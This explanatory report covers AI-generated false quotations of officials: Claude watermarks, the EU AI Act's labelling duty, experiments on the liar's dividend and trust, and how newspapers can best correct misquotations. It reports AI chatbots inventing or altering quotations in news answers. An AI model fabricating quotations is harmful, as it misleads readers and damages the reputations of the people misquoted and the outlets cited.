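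A watermark doesn't settle who wrote the text either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI text. Anthropic says that light proofreading usually leaves too little of a mark to detect, but that a translation carries one because Claude chooses every word. If Tennick's ministry used Claude to translate her speech, the English version could be marked throughout and still be faithful to what she said. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* adds that researchers have put false watermarks on human-written text, so even a clear result could be wrong.

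### The European duty to label AI text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a minister's decision. The duty falls on whoever uses the AI system professionally, not on a platform that only hosts the text. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

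The duty does not apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the review must examine the substance of the text and include at least fact-checking. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval is not enough. If anyone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

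A false quotation can therefore lawfully appear without a label in a reviewed article. Suppose a newspaper uses AI to draft a report, and the draft contains a sentence falsely attributed to Tennick. If an editor checks the facts properly but misses that sentence, the exception probably still applies, because the guidelines require a real review and don't rule out the exception over one missed error. If the editor corrects only the grammar, the newspaper could be fined for failing to label the article. The false quotation itself would still be a matter for press regulators or libel law.

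It may be hard to tell afterwards which of these happened. According to Freshfields, publishers that follow the code must name the person with editorial responsibility and document how they organise reviews, but they don't have to record each text's review. A note of who checked each quotation, and against what, would give the newspaper useful evidence and protect its readers.

The exception also covers the genuine statement that Tennick approved. The European Commission gives the example of an AI-generated safety warning that a public official approves before the responsible agency sends it out. A chatbot's private answer to one user falls outside Article 50(4) because nobody has published it, so the duty does not cover false quotations that assistants give directly to readers.

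An article without a label may still contain a fabricated quotation, either because it passed a review that missed the error or because the publisher ignored the law. A label means that AI helped produce the text, which may still quote the minister correctly.

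## What fabricated quotations do to public trust

Labels and detectors will miss some false quotations, so readers will see them presented as ordinary news. The argument that this damages public trust has five steps: people see invented quotations, some believe them, the belief changes their view of the official or the policy, they trust the outlet less when the error comes out, and their distrust spreads to accurate news and officials' real statements.

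No study seems to have followed a fabricated quotation through all five steps, so the evidence comes from separate experiments, many of which used videos, pictures or whole news stories.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People see invented quotations | Inferred from error rates and surveys of news habits |
| Some people believe them | Direct, from experiments with invented political statements |
| The belief changes their view of the official or the policy | Direct for fake videos, mixed for text |
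| Discovery lowers trust in the outlet | Direct for a false news story, inferred for a quotation |
| Distrust spreads to accurate news and true quotations | Direct for real remarks that a politician denies, otherwise mostly inferred |

### How many people see invented quotations

A small but growing share of the public gets news directly from chatbots, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The weekly share is 10% worldwide but isn't rising in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

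In the EBU and BBC evaluation, about one in 21 answers had a significant quotation problem. If people who use chatbots for news each ask five questions a week, about a fifth of them, or roughly 2% of the public, would get at least one such answer that week. The share who see an invented quotation from an official would be smaller, because the error rate includes altered quotations and speakers who hold no office. But this rough estimate leaves out newspapers and social media.

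Sceptics can fairly call this a small problem. *Echoes of Doubt* cites research showing that internet users come across misinformation less often than commonly assumed, though public concern about it is fairly high. *The Liar’s Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) mentions a survey in which 89% of Americans said they encountered made-up news at least sometimes. But that figure measures what people think they have seen, and some people call a story made up because they dislike it. Schiff and colleagues also summarise the opposing view that false news is a small part of what people read and may reach mainly strong partisans. An invented insult will change few votes if it reaches only people who already despise the minister it is attributed to.

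Forgers also didn't need language models, as the false tariff headline about Kevin Hassett showed. This is a good reason to doubt that language models have transformed propaganda. It is less reassuring about accidents, because a reporter who asks for a summary can get a false quotation without intending to invent anything. National averages can also hide local damage, since a false quotation from a mayor may reach only the town whose residents vote for her.

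### From belief to opinion

Readers can rarely tell from the text alone that a quotation is invented, so some will certainly believe it. It is less clear how much effect that belief has.

In an experiment PsyPost describes, deepfakes lowered support for politicians but did not change viewers' broader political beliefs. Americans who watched a fake video of Nancy Pelosi, for example, did not start to support the Capitol riot. Watching the video twice did more damage to her reputation among the American participants, but it didn't make the claims more believable. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the week, though a deepfake could still hurt a candidate if the election fell within that week.

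Text probably does less damage than video, as it did in Dan's experiment with fake scandals.

An invented quotation could also make a policy look more popular or respectable by claiming that a well-known politician supports it. *Politicians misinformation its correction and partisanship in Italy* tested something close to this with false statements about the minimum wage, COVID-19 vaccination and working hours. Attributing a statement to a politician did not always make people more likely to agree with it. The evidence that fabricated quotations can discredit a politician is therefore stronger than the evidence that they can use a politician's name to win support for a policy.

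### Who gets the blame

When an AI assistant misquotes a news report, some people blame the news organisation. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports the results of a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK about errors in AI-generated news. In the survey, 36% said AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate, and 31% wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce the rules. On a separate question, 35% instinctively agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors. For content associated with a news provider's name, 23% said the news provider should carry responsibility even if AI summarisation caused the error.

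The BBC concludes that an error in an AI summary can reduce confidence in the outlet named beside it. That seems likely, but these questions measure opinions about responsibility. To measure lost trust, researchers would have to show some people a misquotation, tell them about the error, and compare their trust in the outlet with the trust of people who saw an accurate quotation.

People's trust in a news outlet can also carry over to an AI assistant that cites it. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a publishers' trade body. More than 90% trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with about 25% when they felt neutral about the source and 10% when they completely distrusted it. In the same survey, 37% didn't realise that AI tools can fabricate information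 or sources. AOP has an interest in showing that AI companies depend on publishers, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, people are most likely to believe a false quotation when the assistant cites a trusted broadcaster for it, and those broadcasters also have the most trust to lose.

The best evidence on how an exposed error affects trust is an experiment by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023), in *The Corrections Dilemma*. They showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for the Islamic State group. They based the post on a real story that CBC later retracted. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction from CBC, a message from an outsider who questioned the story, both, or neither.

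The outsider's message alone lowered trust in CBC by 0.06 points on a four-point scale, or 0.07 standard deviations. This is a tiny effect from a single tweet about an outlet that most Americans don't know well. This is a guess, but a reader who discovers that a familiar newspaper invented a minister's words might react more strongly, because made-up quotations look dishonest even when a careless search caused them.

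### When a politician denies a real remark

If people know that false quotations exist, a politician can more easily disown a true one. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a public figure gains by calling a true report fake.

Schiff and colleagues tested it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In two of the experiments, some watched a video clip and others read a transcript. The results are especially relevant here because a transcript of a short remark is very close to a quotation.

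The researchers then added a response they had written themselves. One version called the story false and stressed how hard it is to know what is true. Another called it false and blamed the politician's opponents. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each response raised support for the politician compared with no response. The figures for text combine four experiments.

| False claim | After text | After video |
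|---|---|---|
| Stresses uncertainty | +0.17 | No significant effect |
| Blames opponents | +0.21 | No significant effect in 2021, +0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the remark and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one of the two false claims. Even supporters of the opposing party were slightly less opposed after seeing a false claim.

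Participants in the last experiment were asked whether the politician "really said" the words. When the politician gave no response, 44% believed so, compared with 36% after the claim about uncertainty and 35% after the claim that blamed opponents. The claims increased uncertainty more than disbelief. This may be enough to protect a politician, because voters who can't decide whether a remark is real have little reason to punish it. The earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, found no significant difference in belief between the claims and no response, so this result needs to be replicated.

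A politician who lies about a quotation may not need to call it fake news. Another of the experiments compared three responses to a written remark. Calling the story misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than an apology, while a plain denial produced 0.05 more, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two denials wasn't significant either. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that politicians may gain no more from such lies today than liars always have.

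The researchers expected false claims of misinformation to reduce trust in the media, but found no such effect in any of the four comparisons with a politician saying nothing. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. One false denial seems to help the politician without doing much additional harm to the press. Repeated denials over several years might do more harm, but the experiments did not test this.

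Video may no longer protect reporters as well as it did. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either a false claim that the video was a deepfake or an apology, both written by the researchers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the two politicians' leadership ability at an average of 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

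Comparing the lie with an apology may make it look more useful than it is. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has admitted it, so ratings would fall even if nobody had heard of deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues used a harder test, comparing false claims about video with silence. Grohmann and colleagues calculated that only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain came from people judging the video to be fake. The participants were mostly students, and they knew little about the politicians beforehand.

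As in the American experiments, the false claim had no direct effect on trust in the media. People who judged the footage more likely to be fake trusted the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20) and can't show which caused the other.

Publishing the recording can reduce the liar's dividend, which is the support a politician gains by falsely denying a true report. A fact-check may also help. When Schiff and colleagues followed one false claim with a fact-check that rejected it, the politician's gain disappeared, although it had been only 0.08 standard deviations. None of these studies first told participants about a newspaper that had printed an invented quotation. A politician could cite such a case as a convincing example in a denial, but whether this would make the denial more effective is untested.

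### Why distrust can help a trusted newspaper

Trust in news worldwide has fallen to 37%, the lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, according to the University of Oxford. In the institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people, trust fell in 29 of 48 markets. These figures can't show how much of the fall, if any, is due to invented quotations, because many other things also affect trust.

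To isolate the effect of worrying about fakes, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper, described in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took one of two quizzes. One showed three pairs of pictures and asked which had been made with AI. The other used similar pictures but asked in which countries they were taken. Readers answered 28% of the AI questions correctly, compared with 88% of the geography questions, so the AI quiz was an unpleasant surprise for most who took it.

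Concern about misinformation was 0.31 standard deviations higher after the AI quiz. Trust in news outlets and social platforms fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell slightly. (In their 2025 working paper, Campante and colleagues had put the overall fall at 0.1.) Yet over the next three days, readers who had taken the AI quiz visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than readers who had taken the geography quiz. After five months, their subscription rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher, which meant about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues estimate that the extra subscriptions would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

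Their explanation is that readers care about how outlets compare. Suppose an ordinary outlet's reports contain an amount of error $\sigma_o$ and a trusted outlet's contain $\sigma_t$. AI fakes add $\Delta$ to the first. The trusted outlet filters out some of them, so they add only $\alpha\Delta$ to the second, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The trusted outlet's advantage is then

$$(\sigma_o + \Delta) - (\sigma_t + \alpha\Delta) = (\sigma_o - \sigma_t) + (1 - \alpha)\Delta$$

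Both outlets get worse, but the gap between them grows, so a reader may trust the better one less than before and still have more reason to read it.

This is the best evidence against the idea that fakes must lead to a general collapse of trust, but it applies mainly to loyal readers. About 94% of the participants already subscribed, and the comparison group rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.91 out of 3. Visits rose among heavy readers but barely changed among light readers. In February 2026, a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation.

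The quiz also contained no suggestion that *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had printed a fake. In the model, a newspaper that copies quotations from a chatbot without checking them has an $\alpha$ close to 1, and its advantage stops growing. It would gain nothing from the public worry that helps a careful paper.

### What a correction can repair

In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, 63.3% of people who saw no correction believed the false story about the executioner. Belief fell to 19.0% among those who saw CBC's retraction, but only to 53.2% among those who saw the outsider's message.

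Part of the difference arose because the two messages weren't equally forceful. CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the outsider asked why anyone had published such an unreliable source. That imbalance is realistic for misquotations, because an outsider usually can't prove that a politician never said something. The reader who spotted the false Poilievre quotation could only ask the *Times* reporter where it came from. Based on these results, most people who see such a question will go on believing the quotation until the newspaper admits the mistake.

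Showing both the retraction and the outsider's questions reduced belief less than showing the retraction alone. Perhaps the questions made the matter look like a dispute. Editors may therefore reduce belief more with a note stating plainly that the official did not say the words than with one describing the complaints about them.

Even a clear retraction may not fully undo a fabricated quotation's effect on what readers believe. Goncalves, Libgober and Willis (2023) found that people changed their beliefs roughly one-third less in response to a retraction than to new evidence carrying the same information. They suggest that retractions are harder to process because they are information about information.

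Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Orla Tennick, the invented fisheries minister, opposes reopening the harbour, and a fabricated quotation raises that estimate to 80%. A fully effective retraction would bring it back to 50%. A retraction that is one-third less effective, measured in log odds, would lower it only to about 61%.

When an official has been misquoted, the newspaper can often avoid this problem by printing what the official really said. The real words give readers new evidence, so they don't have to work out what to disregard. A correction to an altered quotation might read: "An earlier version of this article misquoted Orla Tennick. She said the harbour would stay closed until engineers say the breakwater is safe, not until it is safe." If the quotation was misattributed, the correction can name the real speaker.

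When a quotation is wholly invented, the newspaper has no original wording to restore. It can still print a genuine statement on the same subject, as the *Times* did for Poilievre, but it should give the date and say that the statement comes from another occasion. Otherwise readers may take it for the correct version of a remark that was never made. Nobody seems to have tested whether supplying real words works better than only withdrawing the false ones, though the results of Goncalves and colleagues suggest it would.

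Party loyalty will limit the effect of any correction. In the Italian experiments, corrections generally reduced agreement with false statements, but less so when people liked the politician who had supposedly made the statements. In Freitag and colleagues' experiment, the improvement was smaller among Republicans than among Democrats and independents.

### Does admitting the mistake cost trust?

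Retracting an error usually lowers trust a little. CBC's retraction lowered trust in the broadcaster by 0.11 points on a four-point scale (0.12 standard deviations), compared with saying nothing about a mistake that nobody else had mentioned. It also made people's beliefs more accurate, by 0.91 standard deviations. Trust fell most among people who trusted the media most, who are probably a newspaper's best customers.

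If an outsider had already questioned the story, a retraction lowered trust by a further 0.08 to 0.11 points. The order in which people saw the two messages made no measurable difference to trust. These results don't establish that editors should keep quiet about errors, because the experiment measured trust immediately after one error. It couldn't measure what happens to a newspaper that gains a reputation for hiding its mistakes. Trusting News' *Be loud about mistakes and how you correct them* cites research in which fewer than half of US adults said that journalists admit and take responsibility for mistakes at least some of the time.

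Explaining a correction may restore some of the lost trust. In an experiment with 178 people, de Vos, Iordanou and Chinn (*Explain Yourself*, 2026) found that corrections to science and technology articles made the author seem less expert. An explanation of why corrections are valuable improved trust in the article and its author, and offset some of the damage to trust in journalism. For a misquotation, the newspaper would naturally explain how the words got into the article and how it now checks quotations.

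Journalists can lose trust by correcting other people's false claims. In two Chilean experiments with 1,472 participants, *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found that political fact-checks reduced false beliefs, but people who read them trusted the news less and thought the media more biased. The effect was greatest when the fact-check debunked a claim that suited the reader's own side. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes a similar loss of trust when journalists debunked claims that participants had found plausible. Some readers will probably resent a fact-checker who exposes an invented quotation, especially if the quotation sounded right to them.

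Chatbots may keep people's trust more easily than news outlets when they correct their own errors. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared a chatbot's correction of its own error with corrections from a web page or an expert chatbot. All of them corrected people's beliefs equally well, but only self-correction preserved the chatbot's credibility, and even then some participants did not fully regain their earlier trust. In contrast, CBC's retraction reduced trust more than an outsider's message did. The settings were very different, though, since participants had formed a social connection with the chatbot. Someone who asks an assistant what a minister said may also never return to that conversation, so the assistant would have no chance to correct itself.

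### Late corrections and surviving copies

A correction can't change the beliefs of people who never see it. If a share $s$ of the original readers see one as effective as CBC's, the percentage who still believe the false report is

$$19.0s + 63.3(1 - s)$$

If half of readers see the correction, 41% still believe the report. If only 5% see it, 61% still believe the report, nearly the same as if the outlet had done nothing. Trusting News warns that readers usually have trouble finding corrections in a story. A newspaper can reach more of the people it misled by announcing the correction wherever it promoted the article, including its newsletter and social media accounts, and in print if the quotation appeared there.

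Delaying a correction has much the same effect as making it hard to see. Suppose half of an article's readers arrive on the first day, and the number halves every day after that. A correction added after one day could reach half the readers. One added after 16 days, which is how long the *Times* took to correct the Poilievre quotation, could reach about one reader in 65,000. The true share would be higher because search engines keep bringing some readers to old articles, but most people would still have read the uncorrected version.

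Correcting the article doesn't correct other websites that may have reprinted the quotation, or screenshots that people may have shared. An AI assistant that searches the web could find an old copy and repeat the false quotation, perhaps citing the newspaper. A model may also have learned the quotation in training, and changing the web page won't remove it from the model. No published study seems to have measured how long misquotations stay in search results or AI answers after a correction.

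Users are unlikely to discover the correction. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of people who actively use AI for news trust it, but only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. In the Ipsos survey, almost half of those who trusted a source said they would click on at least one link. But clicking one link is much less than checking regularly, and people may also overstate how often they check.

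Newspapers can make the surviving copies easier to expose by repeating the false quotation in the correction. If a newspaper silently deletes the quotation, someone who later searches for the words will find only the copies. The denial should be in the same sentence as the quotation, so that a search engine or chatbot that extracts the sentence is less likely to present the false words as real. The newspaper should also contact any outlet that republished the article under an agreement, since that outlet may not know the article has changed.
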